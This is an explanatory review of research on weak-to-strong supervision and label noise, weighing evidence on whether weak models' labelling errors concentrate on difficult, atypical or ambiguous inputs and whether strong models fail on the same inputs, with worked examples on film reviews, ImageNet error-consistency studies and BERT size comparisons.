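# Evidence that weak models' errors concentrate on difficult and atypical inputs

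## Weak labels, difficult inputs and the points in dispute

A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Often another model supplies the labels. When a less capable model labels the training data for a more capable one, researchers call the first the weak model (or weak supervisor), the second the strong model (or strong student), and the labels weak labels. Some weak labels are wrong, and researchers disagree about whether the errors are spread evenly over the data or fall mostly on inputs that are difficult, rare or open to dispute. The answer affects how one can correct weak labels and what a strong model learns from them.

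People train on weak labels partly because expert annotators are slow and expensive, while a small model labels text for almost nothing. The labels may also come from several sources at once. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) mentions models of different sizes, heuristic rules, language models that act as judges, and domain experts.

The other reason comes from research on AI safety. Developers steer today's language models partly with human ratings of their output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when raters no longer can. Models that far outstrip their raters do not yet exist, so they used a small model in place of the human raters. They fine-tuned this weak model (trained it further on a specific task) with correct labels, had it label new examples, and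 fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between the weak model and this comparison model that the student closes. If the weak model is right 70% of the time, the comparison model 90% and the student 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study with the same arrangement, in which a model with half a billion parameters labels the training data for one with four billion.

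The analogy between weak models and human supervisors depends partly on whether they make similar errors. Burns and colleagues list as a limitation that today's weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from those people will make when they try to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Difficult, atypical and ambiguous inputs

A weak label is a label produced by a weak model, whether or not it is correct. For example, a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might give "Two hours I will never get back" the weak label *positive*. The gold label, which is taken as correct because experts or several annotators agreed on it, is *negative*.

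"The plot is thin, the jokes are old, and I laughed the whole way through" is a *difficult* input for a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, because most of its words usually appear in bad reviews, though hardly any human reader would hesitate over it. "Pure dead brilliant, so it wis" is *atypical* because few training examples look like it, but its label is plain to anyone who knows Glasgow speech. "Exactly like all his other films" is *ambiguous* because informed people can defend either label. These properties overlap in practice, and a small model may well get all three sentences wrong. Training on more Scottish reviews might help with the second sentence, but more data would not settle the third, since either label is defensible.

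In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) distinguish atypical examples, which are rare but valid, from outliers, which come from a different source, such as a tax form in a set of reviews. They suggest that outliers might be filtered out and that it may help to collect more atypical examples. They count wrong gold labels as another source of apparent hardness, and object that "hardness" has no agreed definition, so methods that seem to measure one thing actually measure several. When they tested 13 methods on eight kinds of hardness, how well a method did depended on the kind.

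Difficulty can be scored in more than one way. Burns and colleagues train models of increasing size on correct labels and define an example's difficulty as the smallest size at which that model and all larger ones get it right. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use a single model and record the probability it gives to each example's gold label after each pass through the training data. The mean of these probabilities is the model's *confidence* on an example, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. The researchers call an example easy to learn if confidence is high and variability is low, hard to learn if both are low, and ambiguous if variability is high.

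In a data map, an "ambiguous" example is one on which the model's predictions fluctuated during training, whether or not people could reasonably disagree about the answer. Some of the examples Swayamdipta and colleagues give come from WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense. One contrasts Aaron, who can keep hitting the snooze button, with Samuel, who cannot, and asks which of them has to be at work at ten. The researchers judge both names equally plausible, yet the sentence is in the hard-to-learn region. Another contrasts a woman who dated many people at once with one who did not, and asks which was in an exclusive relationship. The dataset's label mistakenly names the woman who dated many, and this example is in the ambiguous region. The regions also depend on the model used to draw the map, and Swayamdipta and colleagues note that an example may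 change region when the architecture changes.

### A thousand reviews

In a hypothetical example, a weak model labels 1,000 reviews, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. Half the reviews are positive and half negative, with the same mix of easy and hard in each class. The model mislabels 4% of the easy reviews (36 errors) and 70% of the hard ones (70 errors), so 66% of its 106 errors fall on a tenth of the inputs.

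| Reviews | Number | Wrong weak labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, easy | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Positive, hard | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Negative, easy | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Negative, hard | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 106 | 10.6% |

Comparing weak labels with gold labels class by class shows 53 errors in 500 positive reviews and 53 in 500 negative ones, a rate of 10.6% in each class. That is more than twice the error rate on easy reviews and between a seventh and a sixth of the rate on hard ones. Real data can also have the same mix of difficulty in each class. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues deliberately balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level of their coding data, so that no model could guess the label from the difficulty alone.

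If an expert has time to relabel only 100 reviews, relabelling the 100 hard ones removes 70 errors, while relabelling 100 at random removes about 11. But the expert needs to know which reviews are hard. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly says that if one treats weak-to-strong training as data selection, the key challenge is to identify which weak labels are correct.

A per-class table rests on what may be called a class-level noise model. In plain words, once you know an input's true class you know its risk of a wrong label, and nothing else about the input matters. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, write the assumption as

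$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid x, y = i) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i) = T_{ij},$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ its true class and $\tilde{y}$ the label it received. The table $T$ of these probabilities is the transition matrix. For the thousand reviews it has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.106 off it. With input-dependent error the $x$ does not drop out, so two inputs of the same class can run different risks. Islam and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 5. As specks of noise fill in its gaps it comes to look like an 8, and 8 becomes a plausible label for it, while a clean 5 in the same class stays easy to recognise.

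An average error rate can hide inputs on which the weak label is wrong more often than right. For two-class problems, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two classes' error rates at any given input to add up to less than 1, which keeps the label informative at every input and not only on average. The class-wide rates for the thousand reviews add up to 0.212, but on the hard reviews, where the rate is 70% in either class, the sum is 1.4. Flipping the weak labels on those reviews would make them more accurate.

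### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of weak labels tend to conflate three claims: that weak models' errors concentrate on few inputs, that those inputs are also hard for the strong model, and that one error rate per class therefore describes weak labels inaccurately. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and the second can be true even if the third is false.

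The claim that errors concentrate on a few inputs is trivially true if one picks those inputs by looking at the errors. Any weak model that makes 106 errors on 1,000 inputs makes all of them on 10.6% of the inputs. The group must instead be defined beforehand by something other than the model's own errors, perhaps an annotator's judgement, the rarity of the wording or a score from other models. The size-based difficulty score can fail this requirement, because any example that a model in the series gets wrong receives a difficulty above that model's size. If the same model then serves as the weak supervisor, its errors on those examples fall on "difficult" inputs by definition, so they are not evidence of concentration. Burns and colleagues call doing poorly on hard examples and well on easy ones a natural type of systematic error in weak labels, which is a reasonable expectation but still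 needs to be measured.

Even if the weak model's errors concentrate on hard inputs, the strong model may not struggle with the same inputs. The relevant errors are its residual errors, the ones it still makes when trained on gold labels. Suppose two strong models each make 30 residual errors on the thousand reviews, so that both are 97% accurate. One makes 27 of them on the hard reviews and 3 on the easy ones. The other makes 3 on the hard reviews and 27 on the easy ones, an error rate of 3% in both groups, so the hard reviews are no harder for it than the easy ones. The weak labels are identical in both cases, so inspecting the weak model's mistakes cannot show which strong model one has.

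Li and Cai prove a related result about what a student inherits from its supervisors. In their two-dimensional example, two sets of weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the same overall spread of errors. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the large part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that the student can represent. Their theory covers linear learners and squared error, and they note that nonlinear fine-tuning breaks the linearity it relies on. The result is therefore not direct evidence about language models trained on weak labels, but it does show that supervisors with equally large errors can produce students with different errors.

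The claim about *class rates* does not follow from the concentration of errors, although it is usually presented as if it did. Suppose the thousand inputs are news articles on ten topics, 100 to a topic, and the weak model mislabels 70% of the articles on one topic and 4% of the rest. There are again 106 errors, and 66% of them fall on a tenth of the inputs. The strong model may find that topic hard as well. Yet a per-class table listing 70% for that topic and 4% for each of the other nine gives the correct error rate for every article, provided the risk is even within each topic. The table was misleading for the reviews because hard and easy inputs shared a class, and concentration had little to do with it.

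The class-level model can also be false without errors being very concentrated. If the weak model mislabels 8% of one half of each class and 13.2% of the other half, it again makes 106 errors in total, and the error rate in each class is again 10.6%. The class-level model is false because the risk varies within each class, but the half with the higher error rate contains only 62% of the errors.

Whether a false assumption does harm depends on how far it is from the truth. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most algorithms until then assumed that label errors depend only on the true class, not on the input, and researchers had studied input-dependent errors less because they are complex to model. The simplest noise models are also mathematically convenient. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*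 that if every label has the same chance of flipping, the noise does not change the expected ranking of candidate classifiers. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, used a hypothesis test to argue that noise in a real dataset is unlikely to depend on class alone. Rejecting the exact assumption does not show that it is badly misleading, so someone who models noise with class-based error rates can accept the test result and still use those rates.

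Some researchers hold that hard inputs are hard for every model, so a weak model errs largely where a strong one would too. Others hold that difficulty depends on the model, and that an input too hard for a small network may be trivial for a large one, or the reverse. A third view, the working assumption behind much of the research on noisy labels, is that error rates for each class describe weak labels well enough, whatever the finer pattern of errors.

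## The view that the same inputs are hard for every model

On this view, difficulty is mostly a property of the data. A photograph taken in bad light is hard for any network to classify, and a better network classifies more of the hard photographs correctly while still getting the easy ones right. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers can download dozens of trained networks and run them on the same pictures.

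### Error consistency

Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs, and otherwise have nothing in common, will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%. They agree on 82% of inputs by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. They call the result error consistency:

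$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ if they erred independently. A κ of 1 means that they err on the same inputs, and a κ of 0 means that their errors coincide no more than expected by chance. For two equally accurate classifiers, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* as the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. κ does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes. This limitation matters with a thousand classes, but not when film reviews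 are classified as positive or negative, because each review has only one possible wrong label.

The thousand reviews show how κ behaves. The weak model mislabels 4% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Suppose a strong model trained on gold labels mislabels 1% of the easy reviews and 40% of the hard ones, and that the two models err independently within each group. Among the hard reviews, for example, the strong model is then equally likely to err whether or not the weak model did.

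| Reviews | Number | Weak model's errors | Strong model's errors | Joint errors | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 36 | 9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 70 | 40 | 28 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 106 | 49 | 28.4 | 0.32 |

The overall error rates are 10.6% and 4.9%, so independent models would share about 5 errors per thousand reviews, but these two share about 28. They agree on 90.17% of the reviews against an expected 85.54%, which gives κ = 0.0463 / 0.1446, or about 0.32, even though κ is zero within both the easy and the hard reviews. The extra overlap arises entirely because both models do worse on the same hundred reviews. The models need not share an architecture, a bias or a flaw in their training data.

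The κ of 0.32 is about half the maximum possible for this pair. Klein and colleagues stress that a gap in accuracy limits κ. The weak model makes 57 more errors than the strong one, so the two must disagree on at least 57 reviews, and κ cannot exceed about 0.61 even if the weak model also makes every error the strong one makes. Comparing a weak–strong pair's κ directly with the κ of two equally good networks would therefore be a mistake.

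### Trivial and impossible images

The highest κ that Geirhos and colleagues found between two networks was 0.793, for an 18-layer and a 121-layer network from different design families, tested on 160 line drawings. This is a small sample, and Klein and colleagues show that the uncertainty about κ can span 0.2 even with 400 trials. Researchers also disagree about what such high values mean. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes them to biases in how the networks choose among answers, and reports an average of only 0.23 between networks on a dataset from monkey experiments.

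Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, used a much larger dataset, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and then trained it again with a different set of random starting weights, order of examples, optimiser, learning rate or architecture, or with several of these changed at once. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the data. κ was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made about as little difference as slight randomness in the order of the graphics card's arithmetic.

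Thirteen of these networks were all correct on 48.2% of the images and all wrong on another 14.3%. If thirteen networks with 69% accuracy erred independently on equally hard images, they would all be correct on less than 1% of the images and all wrong on almost none.

The researchers then repeated the count with 11 models chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. These included a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a heavily compressed network, a network trained without labels, and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. Of the images, 46.0% were "trivial" (at least 10 of the 11 models classified them correctly), 11.5% were "impossible" (at least 10 classified them incorrectly), and 42.5% were in between.

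When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ on the remaining images fell sharply, to nearly zero for many pairs of networks. They conclude that the networks agree because the dataset consists largely of very easy and very hard images, and that removing these images reveals the differences between networks. This resembles the example of the thousand reviews, where κ disappears within each group.

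The test has a flaw, though. The researchers sorted the images by the answers of the networks themselves, and removing the images on which all networks agree is bound to lower agreement somewhat. If there were only two networks, they would agree on none of the remaining images. The effect is milder with 11 or 13, and Meding and colleagues rightly say that any two networks could still have agreed on the images that were left. But sorting the images with one set of networks and computing κ for another would have been more convincing.

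Human judgement provides a check that does not depend on the networks' answers in this way. Nine people looked at 149 pairs of images, each with one image that every network got right and one that every network got wrong. They picked the harder one 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the least successful observer scored 72%. Eight people then described 300 images in more detail. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main object category and 37% on images without one. They averaged 61% on objects shown normally and 34% on objects shown very oddly. The images that every network got wrong therefore include many that are ambiguous or atypical in the ordinary sense, though Meding and colleagues say that no single factor explains the pattern.

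People can tell which images are hard for networks, but they don't necessarily find those images hard themselves. Geirhos and colleagues used κ to measure how often two observers make errors on the same images, beyond what chance would predict. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. The evidence that "every model" struggles with the same inputs therefore does not extend to human supervisors.

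### Wrong gold labels among the impossible images

Meding and colleagues considered whether images that every model gets wrong are mislabeled, and concluded that label errors amplify the pattern but do not cause it. An automatic method flagged about 5,000 likely label errors, which explained only a minor part of the impossible group. They also built a dataset of pure noise images in 100 classes that differ only in how widely pixel brightness varies. These images could not be mislabeled, because each image's class is the setting that generated it. The dataset still split into trivial and impossible images, so the split does not require wrong labels.

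Later evidence suggests that wrong labels account for a good deal more of the impossible group on ImageNet than Meding and colleagues thought. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two projects in which people had relabeled the whole validation set. All 66 classifiers in his main comparison misclassified the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Among those for which the annotators reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a model could name an object that was present and still be marked wrong. Only 11%, or 204 images (0.4% of the validation set), were correctly labeled pictures of a single object for which no model named a class present in the image.

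Guo's group of images is smaller than the one Meding and colleagues describe, because 66 classifiers all fail on fewer images than 11 do, and he finds that the share of wrong labels rises as the group shrinks. His test with four models is a better comparison. All four failed on 10.8% of the images, close to the 11.5% that Meding and colleagues call impossible, and 41.4% of the images in Guo's test that all four failed on had a wrong label. If roughly the same share of the "impossible" images are mislabeled, about two in five of them are not evidence of hardness. Wrong labels can hardly explain the trivial images, the 46% that all the models get right despite being so different.

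Wrong gold labels also inflate κ. Suppose two models on a two-class task each make real mistakes on 5% of inputs, independently of each other, and 2% of the gold labels are wrong. On most inputs with a wrong gold label, both models answer correctly and are both marked wrong. The measured κ is then about 0.25, when it would be about 0 with correct labels. Anyone measuring how often a strong model repeats a weak model's errors needs to check the gold labels on the shared errors first.

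### A shared order of learning

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting points and recorded, at several stages of training, what share of the copies classified each image correctly. For most images, that share was close to 0 or 1, whereas it would have stayed near the average accuracy if the copies had learned independently. As training went on, images moved from the group no copy got right to the group every copy got right, and they rarely moved back.

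An image's accessibility score is this share averaged over the stages of training, so images that networks learn early score high. (Other difficulty scores include prediction depth, which records how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer.) The scores correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 copies and at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet. The pattern also held when networks learned from different samples of the same kind of data. It appeared in text too, when 100 copies of a recurrent network sorted Stack Overflow questions by programming language.

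The researchers then searched for and found cases where the common order breaks down. One was an artificial set of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes that differ in colour and orientation. The networks learned to classify the patches, but different copies learned different patches first, and a shared pattern returned only partly at the end of training. With two overlapping clouds of random points, the copies behaved much like independent learners. The order also disappeared when they gave real photographs of small mammals random labels, which a network can only memorise.

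Noise images produced shared errors for Meding and colleagues but not for Hacohen and colleagues. A likely reason is that Meding and colleagues built their dataset so that some neighbouring classes are much easier to tell apart than others, while the two clouds of points used by Hacohen and colleagues have no such easy and hard classes. If so, networks share errors when the data contain large differences in difficulty, and training them in the same way is not enough to produce shared errors. In Meding and colleagues' dataset, the differences in difficulty lie largely between classes, so a table of error rates by class could describe much of the shared difficulty.

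The data alone don't determine the order in which a model learns examples. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, an older method that adds up many simple classifiers, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The order in which it learned them had a correlation of only 0.35 with the order in which neural networks did. When AdaBoost used features extracted by a trained network, its accuracy rose considerably, but the correlation dropped to 0.05. The claim should therefore be limited to neural networks trained on natural data. This still covers most uses of weak labels, since the weak and strong models are usually both neural networks.

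### Do the results hold for models of unequal accuracy?

The networks in Meding and colleagues' controlled experiment all had accuracies between 65.87% and 71.47%, a much smaller difference than that between a weak model and a strong one. Equally good networks could plausibly make similar mistakes while a much better network made quite different ones, so the κ of 0.7 alone is little evidence about weak supervision. The comparison of 11 unlike models helps somewhat, but the evidence for weak–strong pairs comes mainly from other experiments.

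Hacohen and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early image network, and ResNet-50 learn ImageNet images in a similar order. AlexNet has an error rate of 45% and ResNet-50 has one of 24%, yet their accessibility scores, which measure how early in training each image is learned, had a correlation of 0.87. When the two had equal accuracy during training, only one of them classified an image correctly in few cases. After AlexNet stopped improving, ResNet-50 learned the remaining images that AlexNet could classify, then learned new ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared a small network, which reached 56% accuracy, with a version of it that could compute only linear functions, which reached 43%.

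In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%. For each pair, they measured the share of inputs that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate one got wrong. This share should be small if the same inputs are hard for both models. It was below 9% in every pair and below 5% in 76% of pairs, and it fell as the gap in accuracy grew.

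These figures need a baseline, because chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If two models with AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracies erred independently, the weaker would be right where the stronger was wrong on 0.55 × 0.24, or 13%, of inputs, so a ceiling of 9% is evidence of shared difficulty. For a pair with accuracies of 21% and 83%, however, independent errors would give under 4%. A low figure for such a pair shows very little, because a model that is usually wrong will rarely be right where a good one is wrong, even if their errors are unrelated. The evidence is strongest for pairs whose accuracies differ moderately.

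The pattern extends beyond photographs of everyday objects to *hyperspectral* images, which record many wavelengths of light for every pixel. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten designs that classify such pixels with clearly different success. They still misclassified many of the same pixels, including 1,779 that all ten got wrong. Almost all of these 1,779 belonged to two classes, so here too a good part of the shared difficulty would show up in error rates by class.

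Some individual inputs are exceptions. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (*Deconstructing Distributions*, 2022) plotted the chance of a correct answer on a single image against the overall accuracy of the networks that classified it. Some images were easy even for poor networks and some were hard even for the best, as the shared-difficulty view predicts, but on others better networks did worse. They assembled 1,000 images on which accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as general accuracy rose by 20. They selected those images for this behaviour, so the set does not show how common it is, and such images were much rarer for pretrained networks. Their main experiments compared networks at different stages of training, which is not quite the same as comparing small models with large ones.

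Some models are exceptions too. A more accurate model usually gets right nearly everything a less accurate one does, but *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) finds that this is not true of models that perform unusually well on unfamiliar images.

Even where the rule holds, it holds more for the strong model's errors than for the weak model's. Of the strong model's 49 errors on the thousand reviews, 28 (57%) fall on reviews that the weak model also mislabels, where chance would give about 11%. But 78 of the weak model's 106 errors fall on reviews that the strong model gets right. A weak model's errors can therefore help predict where a strong model may fail, even if the strong model would avoid most of them. The proportions need to be measured separately for language models, because the only text experiment by Hacohen and colleagues compared copies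 of a single architecture rather than a weaker model with a stronger one.

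## The view that small and large models fail on different inputs

A larger language model is usually more accurate than a smaller one. It could keep all the smaller model's correct answers and add new ones, or it could improve on many inputs while getting worse on others. In the second case, the smaller model is right on some inputs where the larger one is wrong, so a single ranking of inputs by difficulty for all models is at best an approximation.

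In the most careful test, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) looked for individual inputs on which larger models do worse. They trained BERT, a language model that is pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a task, in five sizes from 4 layers to 24 (MINI, SMALL, MEDIUM, BASE and LARGE). They pretrained each size ten times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, again with different seeds. This gave them 50 models of each size for each of three tasks. Most of their analysis concerns MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The other tasks are QQP, where it decides whether two questions from Quora have the same meaning, and SST-2, where it decides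 whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative.

### Why two single runs mislead

The obvious way to test whether small and large models fail on different inputs is to fine-tune one of each and list the inputs that only the small one gets right. When Zhong and colleagues compared BASE with LARGE in this way, LARGE was worse on 4.5% of MNLI inputs and better on 7%, for a net gain of 2.5 points. The larger model appears to have lost some ability on that 4.5%.

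Two BASE models that differ only in their finetuning seed give different answers on about 8% of inputs, although their accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Because their accuracies are so close, each model is right where the other is wrong on up to 4% of inputs. Retraining BASE can therefore seem to lose nearly as many correct answers as replacing it with LARGE. If the pretraining seed also differs, the models disagree on 10% to 11% of inputs.

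The researchers therefore define the *instance accuracy* of an input as how often models of a given size get it right, averaged over seeds:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_i^s = \mathbb{E}_{P,F}[c_i^s].$$

Here $c_i^s$ is 1 if a model of size $s$ answers input $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the pretraining seed, and $F$ is the finetuning seed. Instance accuracy averages correctness over many models on a single input, unlike ordinary accuracy, which averages one model's correctness over many inputs. If 45 of the 50 MINI models and 10 of the 50 LARGE models get an input right, its estimated instance accuracy is 0.9 for MINI and 0.2 for LARGE. Zhong and colleagues call an input *decaying* if its true instance accuracy is lower for the larger size.

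Their results can also be used to calculate what share of a model's errors would recur after retraining. They split the average error for each model size into squared bias and variance due to the seeds. On a single input, the squared bias is the square of the chance of an error, which is also the chance that two independently trained models of that size both err. LARGE has an error rate of about 16.1% on MNLI and a squared bias of 11.1%, so a second LARGE model would repeat about 69% of the first one's errors. For MINI, the share is about 79%. The corresponding error consistency (κ) is about 0.63 between two LARGE models and 0.72 between two MINI models, close to the 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found between image networks. Nearly a third of a single LARGE model's errors therefore depend on the training run, and another run would produce different errors in their place.

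### A baseline that mixes the sizes

Averaging over runs reduces the noise but does not remove it, so LARGE will still appear to do worse on some inputs when it doesn't. To estimate how many such inputs there are when comparing MINI with LARGE, Zhong and colleagues put five of the ten pretrained MINI models and five of the ten LARGE models in group A, and the rest in group B. Both groups contain the same mixture of sizes, so any difference between them on an input is due to chance.

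They then pick a threshold $t$, such as −0.4, and make two counts. One is the share of inputs on which LARGE's estimated accuracy is at least 0.4 below MINI's. The other is the share on which group A's is at least 0.4 below group B's. The expected difference between these shares is a lower bound on the true share of decaying inputs:

$$\mathrm{Decay} \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\widehat{\mathrm{Decay}}(t) - \mathrm{Decay}'(t)\right].$$

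On average, the method can understate the number of decaying inputs but not overstate it. Suppose there are ten independent models of each size, and MINI and LARGE models both get a certain input right half the time. The comparison of MINI with LARGE will show a drop of 0.4 or more by chance in about 5.8% of experiments. The mixed groups will show one equally often, so the false alarms cancel on average. If LARGE models are instead right 80% of the time and MINI models 50%, the comparison of sizes produces a false alarm in under 0.1% of experiments, but the mixed groups do so in about 4%. The subtraction then removes more false alarms than the comparison of sizes produced. An input on which LARGE really is worse adds one to the true count and, on average, at most one to the difference between the two measured counts.

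The proof requires the runs to be independent, but five finetuned copies of the same pretrained model are not. Zhong and colleagues got a bound of about 6% for MINI against LARGE when they ignored this and used all 50 models of each size. To get a rigorous bound, they combined the five copies of each pretrained model into one predictor, which left ten independent predictors per size. At a threshold of −0.4, LARGE looked worse on 4.22% of MNLI inputs, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that LARGE is worse than MINI on at least about 4% of inputs, although its overall accuracy is almost 10 points higher. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest bound, which biases the bound upward, but they estimate the bias at no more than about a tenth of the bound.

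The bounds for all three tasks, from the less strict calculation with 50 models per size, are as follows.

| Task | MINI's accuracy | LARGE's accuracy | LARGE better on at least | LARGE worse on at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% | 83.8% | 21.4% of inputs | 5.9% of inputs |
| QQP | 87.3% | 91.0% | 10.7% of inputs | 3.6% of inputs |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 94.8% | 5.7% of inputs | 2.0% of inputs |

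On every task, the inputs that improve outnumber those that decay by at least about three to one. Between BASE and LARGE, which are closer in size, the bounds on MNLI are 10.1% of inputs improving and 2.1% decaying. When the difference in size is larger, more inputs improve and more decay.

### What the decaying inputs are like

LARGE may only appear worse on these inputs because the gold labels are wrong. If MINI repeats an annotator's mistake, LARGE is marked wrong for answering correctly. Zhong and colleagues checked the extreme cases, where LARGE's estimated accuracy is at least 0.9 below MINI's. Hardly any of these are false alarms. For each task, the first author labeled 100 inputs, some decaying and some from the rest of the dataset, without knowing which were which.

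On MNLI, 66% of the decaying inputs had a correct gold label, compared with 86% of the controls. Another 17% of the decaying inputs had a disputable but defensible label, and 9% had a wrong one. Among the controls, both figures were 5%. On QQP, 60% of the decaying inputs and 87% of the controls had a correct label, and on SST-2, 55% and 88% did. The second author repeated the exercise and reached the same qualitative conclusion.

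Label problems therefore explain only part of the decay. The extreme group makes up 0.91% of MNLI inputs. If two thirds of these are labeled correctly, then about 0.6% of the dataset consists of correctly labeled inputs that a MINI model nearly always gets right and a LARGE model nearly always gets wrong. That fraction is small, but the estimate rests on small samples, and nobody re-annotated the milder cases that make up most of the 4%.

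The researchers read the correctly labeled decaying inputs and found no pattern they could interpret. They had only a few dozen examples, so this is weak evidence that no pattern exists. Earlier work had found that larger models without pretraining can fail on rare subgroups, and a systematic search for such groups might reveal a pattern.

The changes still show some regularity across sizes. Among inputs with similar MEDIUM accuracy, those that gain from MINI to MEDIUM also tend to gain from MEDIUM to LARGE. The raw correlation between the two gains is zero, but this is misleading because accuracy cannot exceed 1, so an input that MEDIUM always gets right cannot improve further, however much it gained before. Zhong and colleagues therefore sorted inputs into ten bands by MEDIUM accuracy and measured the correlation within each band. It was positive in every band, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33.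 For the closer sizes SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.40. These correlations are modest, but they would not arise if gains and losses were only accidents of training.

### Strong failures among the weak model's successes

These results suggest that the inputs MINI finds hard do not account for all of LARGE's errors. On the 4.22% of MNLI inputs that cross the −0.4 threshold, LARGE is wrong at least 40% of the time, so these inputs contribute at least 1.7 of its roughly 16 errors per hundred inputs. At least about a tenth of LARGE's measured errors therefore fall on inputs that MINI gets right much more often, some of them because the gold label is wrong. The results leave open whether MINI's own errors concentrate on a few hard inputs.

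This is compatible with a good deal of shared difficulty. The 4.5% that Zhong and colleagues observed for BASE and LARGE is well under the 9% ceiling that Mania and Sra found for pairs of image models. For BERT, the low figure supports shared difficulty, but it stays above zero even after accounting for noise, so there are some exceptions. The practical disagreement is about these exceptions. Someone who used the weak model's errors to predict where the strong model will fail would miss the decaying inputs, since the weak model labels most of them correctly.

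### Newer and larger models

BERT is small by current standards. Its LARGE version has 24 layers, and pretraining all five sizes ten times still took about 3,840 hours on specialised hardware. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with dozens of copies of a modern language model, so recent comparisons rely on one released model per size. They find inputs on which the smaller model does better, but they are worse at separating the effect of size from random variation between training runs. Asking a model the same question ten times, as *Beyond the Mean* (2026) does with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, averages out the randomness in how it generates answers but not in its training.

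The closest recent parallel at the level of single items is Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). He tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with more than 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Larger models did better on 48.1% of the problems.

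Hakim selected the 115 problems because small models did better on them, and he has no equivalent of the mixed groups to show how many would qualify by chance. He treats the fact that all 115 gaps favour the small models as a sign of systematic decline, but his selection guarantees that result. The 7.7% is therefore not comparable with Zhong and colleagues' lower bound, and the share of real reversals could be much smaller.

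He also suggests that large models write long responses that lead them away from correct answers. When he limited the length of responses on these problems, the gap in favour of small models shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points, mostly because the large models gained 26.3 points. Any new prompt would probably have produced some improvement, since he picked problems that large models had failed under the old one, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. But luck doesn't explain all of the results. On grade-school mathematics the gap reversed, from 13.1 points in favour of the small models to 7.7 in favour of the large ones, while on a reading comprehension benchmark it did not shrink at all. If his explanation is even partly right, some failures of strong models result from how people prompt them and are weak evidence of what the models can do.

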